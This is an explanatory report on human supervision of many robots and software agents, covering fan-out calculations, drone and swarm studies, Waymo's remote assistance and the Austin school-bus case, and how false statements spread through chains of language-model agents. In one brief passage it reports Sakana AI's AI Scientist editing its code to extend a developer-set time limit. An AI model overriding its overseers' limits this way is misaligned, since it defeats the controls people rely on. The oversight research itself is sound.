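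Dependence helped in that case because the robots could replace one another, but it does harm when one robot needs another's work. If two robots carry a table and one stops for instructions, the other has to stop too, however long it could have worked without instructions. Its neglect time depends on how quickly the person attends to its partner, and the formula has no term for this.

### Three kinds of waiting

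The formula also assumes that a robot gets attention as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell divide the delay into three parts:

- **Interaction wait:** the robot waits while the person works out what to do and gives the order.
- **Queue wait:** the robot waits while the person deals with another one.
- **Noticing wait:** the robot needs help, but the person hasn't realized it. Cummings and Mitchell attribute this to a loss of "situation awareness", meaning the person's grasp of what is going on.

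The first is already part of the interaction time. Adding the other two gives:

fan-out = NT / (IT + queue wait + noticing wait) + 1

Suppose each delivery robot spends half a minute in the queue and goes unnoticed for two and a half minutes. The fan-out is then 10/(2 + 0.5 + 2.5) + 1 = 3, half the earlier figure. Better controls that halved the interaction time to 1 minute would raise the fan-out to 11 under the original formula, but only to 3.5 when waiting is included.

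The new formula is better read as a penalty for delay than as a count of the robots one person has time to supervise. It treats the time a robot waits unnoticed as time the person is busy, although the person may be idle. A person with three of these robots is busy for only 6 minutes of each 15-minute cycle. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not an accurate prediction.

### An experiment with four simulated aircraft

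To measure the waiting times, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defenses. The drones flew planned routes on their own. The supervisor changed the plans when something unexpected happened, seven times in an easier half-hour session and 13 times in a harder one.

Three people used each of four versions of the software. The first displayed the schedule as a table of text, and the second as a timeline. The third also warned of busy periods and recommended changes. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the supervisor vetoed the action within 30 seconds. This is called management by exception because the person steps in only when something looks wrong.

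The noticing wait was the longest, averaging 264 seconds across all conditions, compared with 82 for the interaction and 35 for the queue. It made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

Cummings and Mitchell then calculated the fan-out for the harder session with and without waiting time. Including waiting time lowered the fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The fall was smallest for management by exception, but even there people sometimes failed to notice that a drone needed a new plan. In the delivery example, a total wait of a minute and a half per interaction would reduce the fan-out by a similar proportion, from 6 to about 3.9.

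The version that gave recommendations, which were meant to save attention, caused the most trouble. People kept adjusting the schedule to remove busy periods the computer had predicted, and this took so much attention that they lost track of the drones. Several problems then came up together and formed long queues.

The 36% is a fall in calculated capacity, and it rests on three people. Everyone supervised four drones, so the experiment didn't show performance breaking down at a particular number. The measured wait for a supervisor to notice a problem is also uncertain. The software counted any time when a drone needed help and the supervisor was doing nothing, so it probably included time when the supervisor had noticed the problem and was thinking about it.

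### One commander and more than 100 vehicles

One person can supervise a much larger team when a single order directs many machines. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a field exercise at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021. It was the last exercise in OFFSET, a program of the US military research agency DARPA. Small drones and wheeled robots searched a mock town for tags that stood for hostile fighters, explosives and intelligence.

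Before each mission, the team wrote a plan of "tactics", such as inspecting the outside of a building. The commander wore a virtual reality headset and released the plan in phases, but could also issue a new tactic and let the software choose nearby vehicles with suitable equipment. The vehicles worked out their own routes. Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments to it, in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*.

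When each order goes to a group, fan-out counts groups rather than single robots. If 2 minutes of attention are enough for a group of ten delivery robots, the original formula allows six groups, or 60 robots. But a mistake in one order now reaches ten robots at once. One OFFSET commander described the start of a mission as light work but very stressful, because a single wrong signal could have very bad consequences.

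In the single-commander shifts that Adams and colleagues describe in detail, the totals above 100 included virtual vehicles, which existed only in a simulator and could not block one another. On November 16, for example, the commander deployed 74 real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and 103 vehicles after the team added 30 virtual ones. The commander also had help from people on the ground, who changed batteries and watched for safety.

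### How often the commanders were overloaded

Adams and colleagues estimated each commander's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Software used these readings to estimate mental, physical, listening and speaking effort, and combined the results with an estimate of visual effort. A total of 60 or more counted as overload.

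Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (about 3%) reached that threshold, or roughly half an hour in 17 hours. The paper's abstract describes the crossings as frequent, and they did occur in eight of the 12 shifts, but they were short, with the longest lasting four minutes and 15 seconds.

The number of vehicles doesn't explain when the overloads happened. The longest came on November 17, when the radio network kept failing and almost no real vehicles were moving. The commander was trying to issue orders through a system that the team had to keep restarting. Later in the same shift, the commander had more than 100 virtual vehicles at work, and the commander's estimated workload mostly stayed in the normal range.

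The commander was overloaded mainly when he or she had to deal with vehicles individually or find out what had happened to them. On November 16, distinguished visitors were watching and the team wanted as many vehicles as possible in the air. The commander usually waited for blocked vehicles to clear themselves, but this time began issuing orders to clear them. More than half of that shift's overload estimates came in the 35 minutes before the visitors left. The shift's longest period of overload came shortly afterwards, while the commander was working out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries.

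The commanders' accounts are consistent with this. Both said choosing particular vehicles for a task added to their workload. One recalled having to pick only virtual drones from a list that also included real ones, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger people nearby. At another point the reported positions were at least half a minute old, leaving this commander "flying blind". Both said communicating with colleagues also added to their workload, though one thought the effect was small except for having to switch attention away from the virtual display and back.

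The 3% could be too high or too low. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the visual part of the estimate was a fixed average from a model of a different task. It could not rise when the commanders had too much to look at. But stress raised their heart rates and made their physical effort look greater than it was. Only two commanders took part, and both had helped develop the system. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, but the study measured their workload, not the quality of their decisions.

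### When the size of the team changes

OFFSET's swarms kept changing size as vehicles returned for batteries or "died" in the simulated fighting. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how such changes affect the person watching. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colors. One drone vanished partway through each clip. The viewers then reported its color and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

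The difficulty rating depended partly on the previous clip. People generally rated a given swarm size no harder, and sometimes easier, when the swarm had just grown by two or four drones than when its size had stayed the same. When it had just shrunk by two, they tended to rate it equally hard or harder, as if some of the earlier effort remained. So a person who loses a few robots may not find the work easier right away.

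These effects on workload disappeared when the swarm grew or shrank by eight drones or more, but accuracy then fell after increases and improved after decreases. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change makes people start afresh. This is only one possible explanation, and they had originally expected larger jumps to move the workload ratings further from normal. The task was also much simpler than commanding a swarm. The viewers gave no orders, and Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most of this kind of monitoring.

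### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo runs a commercial service of driverless cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 people were on duty worldwide as remote assistance agents at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per person on duty, but this ratio isn't a fan-out.

When a Waymo car's software can't resolve a situation, it sends a request to a human agent, who replies with advice that the software can accept or reject. In one case, a car followed a wrong answer and illegally passed a school bus. The agents don't steer the cars or watch over a particular group of them, and an agent may never deal with most of the fleet. The ratio of cars to agents describes how many people Waymo needs to answer the requests, much as a telephone help line needs far fewer staff than it has customers.

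The fleet is also larger than the number of cars on the road, since some cars are charging, being repaired or waiting for passengers. Waymo reports driving more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles each hour, but doesn't report how many cars are in traffic. If a car averages 15 miles an hour including stops, about 1,600 cars are on the road at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. At 10 miles an hour there would be 34 per agent, and at 20 there would be 17.

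How busy the agents are depends on how often the cars ask for help and how long each answer takes. Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week, which is about 34 rides an hour for each agent on duty. If every ride led to one request that took a minute to answer, the agents would be busy for a little over half the time. If only one ride in ten led to a request, they would be busy about 6% of the time. The real request rate isn't public. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, records that Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

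Waymo's cars request help themselves, which removes much of the wait for a person to notice a problem. But this works only for problems the car's software detects. If the software misinterprets a situation with high confidence, the car continues without sending a request, and no human agent is watching.

### Applying the calculation to software agents

These figures don't establish how many software agents one person can supervise, but the formula suggests measuring how long an agent works acceptably without attention and how long it takes to check and redirect it. Counting the agents someone has running is not enough, because the fan-out includes only those that keep performing acceptably.

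Checking agents' work can take a long time. The Magentic-One log that Passi and Singh describe covers a single question about presidents' birthplaces, yet would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. If proper supervision meant reading the whole log, a person could run a second such team only if each team could work acceptably for half an hour unattended. A person who read only the final answers could run many more teams, but would be less likely to catch mistakes made along the way. A faster agent may also need attention more often, as the faster robots in Olsen and Wood's maze did, although it gets more done between checks.

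Neglect time is harder to measure when failure looks like progress. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that is quickly getting closer to its target while driving into a dead end. Judged by its speed toward the target, it does well until it has to turn back. Similarly, the coding agents in the billing job finish files and pass tests while using US dollars for contracts in Canadian dollars, so they have no reason to ask for help. Their neglect time might be hours if measured by output, but it is zero if measured by whether the invoices are right.

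The billing agents aren't independent either. The agent writing the charging code may need the invoices another agent is copying across, so a delay in answering one agent can hold up both. The fan-out formula also includes the minutes the manager spends correcting the currency, but not the work the agents must then redo.

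## What mistakes do supervisors of many machines make, and do the machines pass them on?

A supervisor who has enough time for every machine can still direct them badly. Researchers have recorded people giving orders too late, acting on outdated information, attending to the wrong machine, and trusting an automatic aid too much or too little. The damage depends partly on whether the machines carry out a bad order unchanged, reduce its effect or reject it.

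### Late orders and outdated pictures

The supervisors in Cummings and Mitchell's study were late mainly because they hadn't noticed that a drone needed a new plan. A slow connection can also delay orders, and it makes the supervisor's information out of date. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) measured the effect by having 21 people steer 40 simulated robots around a field to search for 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together.

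Each person searched under three conditions. The first had no delay. In the second, orders took 10 seconds to reach the robots and the positions on the screen were 10 seconds old, so people waited 20 seconds to see an order take effect. The third had the same delays, but the screen also showed where each robot would be when a new order reached it.

People found an average of 19.9 targets when their orders reached the robots without delay and 16.7 when the orders arrived 10 seconds late. Software then predicted the robots' movement by assuming that each would keep its current heading and speed. With this prediction, the average rose to 18.9 under the same delay, recovering about two-thirds of the loss.

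Designers can also plan what a machine should do when it gets no answer. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if a remote assistant doesn't respond, Aurora's driverless trucks should carry out a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway.

### When an early order makes things worse

A swarm may do better if its supervisor leaves it alone for a while after giving an order, an effect Walker and colleagues call "neglect benevolence". The fan-out calculation assumes the opposite, that a machine does worse the longer its supervisor neglects it.

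In the experiment, the supervisor broadcast a compass heading to all 40 robots. The heading each robot received was off by a random angle, often tens of degrees, to imitate errors in a real robot's sense of direction. Every two seconds, each robot averaged its heading with those of its neighbors. The errors gradually canceled out, and connected robots ended up moving the same way. But each new order introduced new errors, so a supervisor who corrected the course every few seconds would keep the swarm scattered.

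The delay forced people to be patient. They gave about 18 orders per search with the delay and 28 without it, and the robots stayed better connected with it. Walker and colleagues regard this as considerable support for neglect benevolence. It supports the claim that waiting helps a swarm settle, but not that it improves the search, because people found fewer targets with the delay. Even with the prediction, when the swarm was also better connected, they found no more targets than without the delay.

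Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems, and they provided a method for calculating the best time to give a new order.

Suppose a group of robots covers half the remaining distance to its goal every 10 seconds. The group is 10 meters east of a marker and heading for a point 10 meters west of it when the supervisor decides it should stop at the marker. If the supervisor sends the new order at once, the group slows down as it approaches and takes about 66 seconds to come within 10 centimeters of the marker. If the supervisor waits 10 seconds, the group covers half of the 20 meters to its old goal and reaches the marker, where a new order keeps it. If the supervisor waits 20 seconds, that is too long, because the group is then 5 meters past the marker and needs another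 56 seconds to return to within 10 centimeters of it.

People can't easily judge this moment, and Nagavalli and colleagues suggest that software should calculate it for them. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) reports a later experiment in which people redirected a swarm of robots from one formation to another. The participants did learn to approximate the best timing, and displays that showed how far the robots had come toward agreement could improve their performance.

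### Attention given to the wrong machine

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013) reprints two experiments by Chen and Barnes on people who supervised ground robots. In the first, 30 people searched a simulated battlefield for 10 insurgents and 10 bombs, using four robots in one session and eight in another. Each robot sent back a small video, which the supervisor had to enlarge to identify a target. While examining one robot's video, a person could easily miss a target in another's.

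Six times per session, a robot also needed a new route. One group had a program called RoboLeader that proposed the routes and was always right in this experiment. The other group planned them by hand.

RoboLeader took over the route planning and left people to decide which video to watch. It shortened the average mission from 23.8 to 20.7 minutes, but made no significant difference to the number of targets people found. People found a smaller share of the targets with eight robots than with four. The share fell from 75% to 61% without RoboLeader and from 77% to 63% with it. They also got nearly half of the questions about the mission right with four robots, but only about a quarter with eight. These included questions about which areas the robots had searched.

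Software can also choose which machine gets attention. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulated 100 robots that shared far fewer supervisors and learned from their corrections, and compared several rules for deciding which robots to help. With the paper's own rule, the fleet achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as with the alternatives. Early in training, the rule left fallen robots where they were and sent supervisors to robots that could still move, because correcting the moving robots taught the fleet more. A supervisor who always helped the robot in the most obvious trouble would have gone to the fallen ones first.

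### Too much or too little trust in an aid

In Chen and Barnes's second experiment, forty people each supervised four robots while resetting gauges and answering spoken questions. For half of them, RoboLeader raised false alarms by proposing routes that no robot needed. For the other half, it missed events and proposed nothing when a robot needed a new route. In each half, RoboLeader was 90% reliable for ten people and 60% reliable for the other ten.

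| RoboLeader's weakness | Stated reliability | Events needing a new route | Events with a proposed route | Needless proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 90% | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms | 60% | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Misses | 90% | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Misses | 60% | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The last row looks odd because RoboLeader handled only two events in ten. The percentages presumably also count it as correct when it rightly proposed nothing.

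Misses did more harm than false alarms. People edited 95% to 98% of the routes correctly when RoboLeader raised false alarms and 65% to 76% when it missed events, depending on its reliability and how crowded the scene was. They found 72% to 96% of the insurgents with false alarms and 52% to 73% with misses. But people whose RoboLeader missed events knew more about the situation, answering 30% to 40% of the questions about it correctly, compared with 16% to 26% for people who got false alarms.

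Chen and Barnes infer that these people kept checking the map for events that RoboLeader might have missed, which left them less attention for the videos. Planning routes by hand doesn't seem to have been the problem, because people with the 60% version had to plan eight routes and those with the 90% version only two, yet the two groups didn't differ significantly in how many insurgents they found.

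This doesn't show that false alarms are harmless. The people who faced misses also had twice as many events to handle, so the groups differed in more than the type of error. False alarms were also easy to recognize, because every real event put a colored square on the map. In an earlier experiment by Chen and Terrence, checking an alarm meant looking at a second monitor, and people who were good at directing their attention became less willing to act on an aid that raised false alarms. People may therefore ignore a correct alarm from an aid that is often wrong, especially if checking takes effort.

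People's ratings of how much they trusted RoboLeader would not have revealed any of this, since they didn't differ significantly between the two types of error. The robots could avoid collisions and drive to a given point, but they would still follow a needless route that the supervisor accepted.

With the 60% version that missed events, people with high spatial ability edited 74% of the routes, and those with low ability edited 56%. People who rated themselves better at controlling their attention edited 73%, compared with 60% for the rest, but this gap disappeared with the 90% version. Only ten people used the 60% version, so each comparison is between groups of about five. In the first experiment, frequent video game players had a better grasp of the situation than other people, but only when RoboLeader helped them.

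### Between the request and the result

A supervisor of software agents can trust them too much by approving work without checking how they did it. Passi and Singh watched the computational biology laboratory look for quick ways to check. In one task, an agent had to work out when a fruit fly's legs were on the ground and when swinging through the air. This took several steps, including calculating the leg tips' speeds from their positions and using those speeds to label each video frame.

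The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. These alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines rose and fell together, something had already gone wrong. But the plot could look normal even if every label had shifted by one frame. Like the RoboLeader that missed events, the plot gave useful warnings, but the lack of a warning was little evidence that nothing was wrong.

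Passi and Singh argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. They also think a pause button is little use unless the person can tell what the agent has done and when to stop it. More detailed instructions may help. In one small test at the laboratory, the agent did slightly better with a detailed prompt than with a sparse one, but the detailed prompt cost more to run.

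An agent can also undo a correct order. Passi and Singh cite the AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI that designs and runs its own experiments. When experiments exceeded the time limit its developers had set, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

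The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating an incident in which a Waymo car passed a school bus that was loading students. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus, and the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and so did the vehicle behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

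This account is preliminary. The NTSB hasn't determined the probable cause, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The account doesn't establish why the assistant answered "No", what the assistant could see, or whether the car would have driven on without an answer. It's also unclear whether the driver behind was following the Waymo car's example, or why the car needed to send the question when it had correctly stopped. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the passing vehicles prompted the question, but the NTSB's page gives only the sequence of events.

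On these facts, the car passed on the assistant's mistake in full, although Waymo's software can reject advice. Other companies describe similar safeguards. Interiano writes that Aurora's trucks act on a suggestion only if they can do so safely. In a letter released with Interiano's, May Mobility writes that every suggestion needs its software's approval, and that the software can reject, adjust or delay it.

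These are the companies' own descriptions, not test results. Such a check should work well against advice that would steer a vehicle into an obstacle. It is probably weaker when the vehicle asks about something its software can't determine, because the software has little to check the answer against. A car could wait until it had independent evidence that the bus had finished loading, but it would sometimes block traffic unnecessarily.

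Software faults may also cause such violations. Austin's schools had already reported 19 cases, and Waymo said a software issue had contributed to cars stopping for a bus and then driving on. In December 2025 it announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles, whose software it said it had fixed in November. Most of the incidents known to US regulators happened after that, and in November 2026 they opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

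### One wrong answer or one wrong broadcast

The assistant's answer went to one car, but in Walker and colleagues' experiment, a heading went to 40 robots. The robots could correct their own misreadings by averaging, but they could not correct a wrong heading from the supervisor. That would be a shared error, like the wrong currency in the billing job.

Suppose a supervisor gets one decision in 100 wrong. If 40 robots each ask a separate question, an average of 0.4 robots will receive a wrong answer. If the supervisor instead broadcasts one decision to all 40, the average is still 0.4, because there is a 1% chance that all 40 are wrong. But the chance that six or more robots receive wrong answers is 1% with the broadcast and only about three in a million with separate questions, provided that the mistakes are independent. Separate answers are therefore much safer when the robots can make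 up for one another's failures.

However, the mistakes may not be independent. An assistant will probably press the wrong button only occasionally, but one who misunderstands what counts as an active signal could give the same wrong answer to car after car. Separate questions also take far more of the supervisor's time, while someone who makes one decision instead of 40 can spend longer checking it.

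A supervisor's answer to one machine can also affect the others later. Hoque and colleagues describe a system that adds each correction to the training data for the control software that all the robots share. A single wrong correction would probably have little effect among many good ones, but the whole fleet could learn a mistake that supervisors made repeatedly. The paper's equations assume that all supervisors respond the same way, so they can't represent a fleet in which one supervisor is wrong and the others are right.

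## What happens to a false statement as it passes from one language-model agent to the next?

A language-model agent draws conclusions from the text it receives and writes something new for the next agent. A robot that receives a wrong heading, by contrast, can follow it or average it with its neighbors' headings, but can't rephrase it. A false statement may become harder to recognize as language-model agents pass it on, or it may lead the next agent to give up a correct answer. Agents also correct some of the false statements they receive.

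### False figures in a chain of financial agents

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that write financial reports. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns the results into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checks the prose for consistency. Each later agent sees only the text from the one before it, so the reviewer can't compare the report with the filings.

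Singh and Pawar ran the chain on 140 questions about real companies. For each question, they changed two or three figures in the researcher's output, 346 in all. They moved dollar amounts up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

In one illustration, a false statement puts Boeing's cost of goods at $71.2 billion, when it was $63.1 billion. The analyst agent uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the text. The report then contains a false cost, a false growth rate and an explanation for a rise that didn't happen.

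GPT-4o and a simple program then checked each agent's output for the planted figures. GPT-4o, which had no sources, flagged whatever looked suspicious, and the program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

| Text checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
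| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the fall in detection came when the analyst turned figures into ratios and the writer turned ratios into prose. The reviewer only edited, and detection hardly changed at that step. In the final reports, 82 of the 346 planted figures (23.7%) escaped both checkers.

Singh and Pawar attribute the fall to the change of form, since a reader has to undo a calculation to find the false cost behind a growth rate. That is probably part of the reason, but a checker also can't find a figure that the writer left out. In a second chain, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, 96.8% of the planted figures were recognizable at the start and 60.7% at the end. The two chains used different models, so their results can't be combined exactly, but some of the "undetected" figures may have been missing from the text.

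By this count, the error shrank as it passed along the unchecked chain, with an average gain of about 0.86 per handoff. The count probably understates the damage, because the false growth rate can stay in the report after the false cost is gone.

A better checker catches more false figures but still misses some. The planted figures were easiest to find in the researcher's text, where Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of them and Qwen3.5-397B found 87.0%. Dollar amounts were harder to catch than percentages. Without the filings, a model can only judge whether a number is plausible, and a large company's costs could plausibly be 13% higher than they are.

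### Gates at every handoff

Singh and Pawar ran three versions of the Gemini chain: one with no check, one with a single check after the last agent, and one with a gate at each of the three handoffs. Each gate was a program that compared the numbers with reference figures, allowed a difference of up to 2%, and attached corrections for the next agent.

| | No check | Check at the end | Gate at each handoff |
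|---|---|---|---|
| Planted figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates removed most of the errors, but they had access to the correct figures. Without them, a gate would have to judge whether each figure was plausible, as GPT-4o did when it found 72.0% of the planted figures in the researcher's text. Singh and Pawar don't report how many correct figures GPT-4o flagged by mistake.

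They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the check at the end only reported errors and no agent could act on the report. The 2.3-point improvement is therefore presumably due to chance. A final check that sent the text back for correction might have done much better, since the program in the first experiment still found 67.1% of the planted figures in the reviewer's text.

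The gates also lowered the quality score, from 4.44 with the final check to 3.93. In 87 of the 266 cases that the gates caught, the false figure disappeared but the next agent failed to insert the right one, which left a gap. The score measures internal consistency, so a fluent report with a false figure can score higher than an accurate one with a gap. The gates' real effect may also be smaller than this drop suggests. Reports with the final check scored 0.28 higher than those with no check, even though the check couldn't change them, so differences of that size can arise by chance. Compared with no check, the gates lowered the score by only 0.23.

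Singh and Pawar propose a formula for how many errors survive. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the shares that escape each gate, then:

survival = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

The measured figure was 16.2%. The paper attributes the difference to rounding and changes of format, which can hide a number from the gate. A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the gates catch errors independently, when gates that work the same way tend to miss the same errors. The second gate caught 51.7% of the planted figures, but the first had already caught nearly all of those. Together the three gates caught 76.9%, only 1.5 points more than the first gate alone. The remaining 23.1% passed all three, more than twice the share that the formula gives.

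The later gates may still have been useful, because catching an error doesn't guarantee that the next agent removes it. The first gate caught 75.4% of the planted figures, yet 70.2% still appeared in the analyst's text. After the second gate, 24.6% appeared in the writer's text, compared with 65.9% in the chain without gates. Repeating a correction may have helped when the first attempt failed.

### When a message replaces a right answer

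The later agents in the financial chain had nothing to check the figures against. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that could check what they were told. One agent sent its reasoning and answer to a second agent, which also received the evidence it needed, such as passages of text or the structure of a database. They kept the question and evidence fixed, and showed the second agent either the first agent's message or a neutral placeholder. The researchers did not plant the first agent's errors.

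The test used five sets of questions and five receiving models. One set asked for database queries in SQL, three required combining facts from several passages, and one tested reading comprehension. The researchers first identified 2,667 cases in which a receiver could answer the question from the evidence alone in at least two of three tries. When the receivers also saw the message, they got 297 of these wrong, or 11.1%. The rate ranged from 1.5% to 32% and was highest for Kimi K2.6 writing SQL.

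These percentages understate the effect of a wrong message because they include cases in which the sender was right. With GPT-4o-mini as both sender and receiver, for example, the sender's SQL was wrong on 92 questions. The receiver solved 17 of these without the message and only 6 with it. That is a drop of about 65%, far more than 11%, though 17 is a small sample.

In 77 of the 82 cases that Gong and colleagues audited (94%), the receiver gave the specific wrong answer in the message. This is answer substitution, in which an agent that would have answered correctly alone adopts the wrong answer it was sent. If the receivers had simply been confused and had picked at random from five plausible wrong answers, they would have matched the message only about 20% of the time. The audited cases all came from questions about passages, so the 94% may not apply to SQL.

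In one case, the question was whether Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter is from the US. According to the evidence, Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut. DeepSeek V3.2 answered "Richter" on its own. After seeing a teammate's message with the answer "Wang", it wrote that the teammate "oddly picks" Wang, then answered "Wang" too, "for consistency". Gong and colleagues examined 60 such cases from DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 in which the models reasoned step by step. In nearly all of them, the model cited the relevant evidence and still followed the message.

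### Controls for label, order and a second look

A receiver might defer to a message because it comes from a "teammate". Gong and colleagues tested this by sending the same wrong messages under different labels, on questions the receiver could answer alone. The table shows how many right answers turned wrong.

| Receiver | Questions | No message | "Teammate" | "Unverified tool" | No label | "Teammate", but told to put evidence first |
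|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64 | 1 | 17 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

Neither the label nor the instruction to put evidence first made a detectable difference. The numbers for Kimi are too small to rule out a modest effect.

The order of the message and the answer didn't explain the result either. When receivers answered before seeing the message, right messages still helped and wrong ones still did harm. A second look at the answer didn't fully explain the result. In a test with 400 questions, GPT-4o-mini reviewed its answer whether or not it had a message. When the sender was wrong, seeing the message turned 34 right answers wrong and 5 wrong answers right.

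A message's conclusion can lead the agent that receives it to give up a right answer, even when the reasoning in the message doesn't support that conclusion. Gong and colleagues took correct messages and changed only the final answer and at most one sentence. After receiving the altered messages, GPT-4o-mini gave up 12 of 48 right answers on one set of questions and 9 of 81 on another. Kimi gave up 3 of 49 and 2 of 83. On SQL, three receiving models together gave up only 1 of 113.

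Asking the receiver to reason step by step worked well against errors that the researchers had inserted. On one set of questions, it cut the rate at which DeepSeek followed those errors from 45% to 9%. It was unreliable against the sender's own errors. GPT-5.4 followed 32% of those when asked to reason step by step and 15% when not, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Studies that insert errors, such as Singh and Pawar's, may therefore make correction look easier than it is.

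### The cost of ignoring messages

If wrong messages do so much harm, one could stop sending them, but this also removes the right ones. For SQL, removing the message raised accuracy by 10.9 points when the sender was wrong and lowered it by 20.7 points when the sender was right. If a share p of the removed messages are wrong, the average change is:

10.9p − 20.7(1 − p)

Removing messages helps overall only if more than about 66% of the removed messages are wrong. On a set of questions where the sender was wrong just 13% of the time, removing a wrong message gained 1.7 points and removing a correct one lost 25.4, so at least 94% of the removed messages had to be wrong for removal to help.

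Gong and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a detector of wrong messages. In the SQL set, 92% of the messages it flagged were wrong, and removing the flagged messages raised accuracy from 40% to 46%. In the set with few errors, only 35% of the flagged messages were wrong, and accuracy fell from 74.2% to 73.0%, a change within the margin of error. It is harder to find a detector accurate enough to be useful when the sender makes fewer errors.

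Instructions to resist wrong messages have a similar drawback. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered a question alone and was then told what other models had supposedly answered. On a broad multiple-choice test, one wrong peer answer reversed 11.2% of the models' right answers, and four matching wrong answers reversed 22.8%. The strongest published defense raised the share of right answers that models kept by 7.9 percentage points, but it lowered the share of right corrections they accepted by 15.3 points.

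Step-by-step reasoning did better on subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer themselves. It helped them both keep right answers (by 7.2 points) and accept right corrections (by 9.6 points). On harder science questions and factual recall, it had the same trade-off as the other defenses. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, also found that general instructions to reason did not reliably solve the problem, and that models are more easily misled by wrong peers than corrected by right ones.

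### When agents correct what they receive

An agent is much more likely to correct a false statement when it can work from something other than the message it receives. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 120 math problems to a chain of four agents and planted a wrong step and a wrong answer in the first agent's output. At first, each later agent saw only the message from the one before. With the model Qwen3-14B, the planted error cut accuracy from 57% to 21%. When the three later agents could also see the original problem, accuracy with the planted error rose to 60%. With the other three models, it rose by 23 to 39 percentage points.

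The improvement came from the content of the problem, not from a longer prompt. When Bu and colleagues replaced every word of the problem with a blank, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell to about 19%. Passing on all the earlier messages without the problem did not bring the same improvement, because those messages included the planted error.

The experiment also included an inspector agent to look for mistakes. On the two Qwen models, it raised accuracy by 61 and 58 points when it was given the original problem, but didn't change the outcome of a single question when it wasn't. On the other two models, an inspector without the problem lowered accuracy by 19 and 13 points when there was no planted error.

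Rereading the original problem doesn't expose a leader's error, because the problem comes from the leader. In the billing job, rereading the manager's order would expose the planner's mistakes, but an agent would need the contracts to find the manager's. Even having the contracts might not be enough, since the receiving agents in Gong and colleagues' study had sufficient evidence and still gave up some of their right answers.

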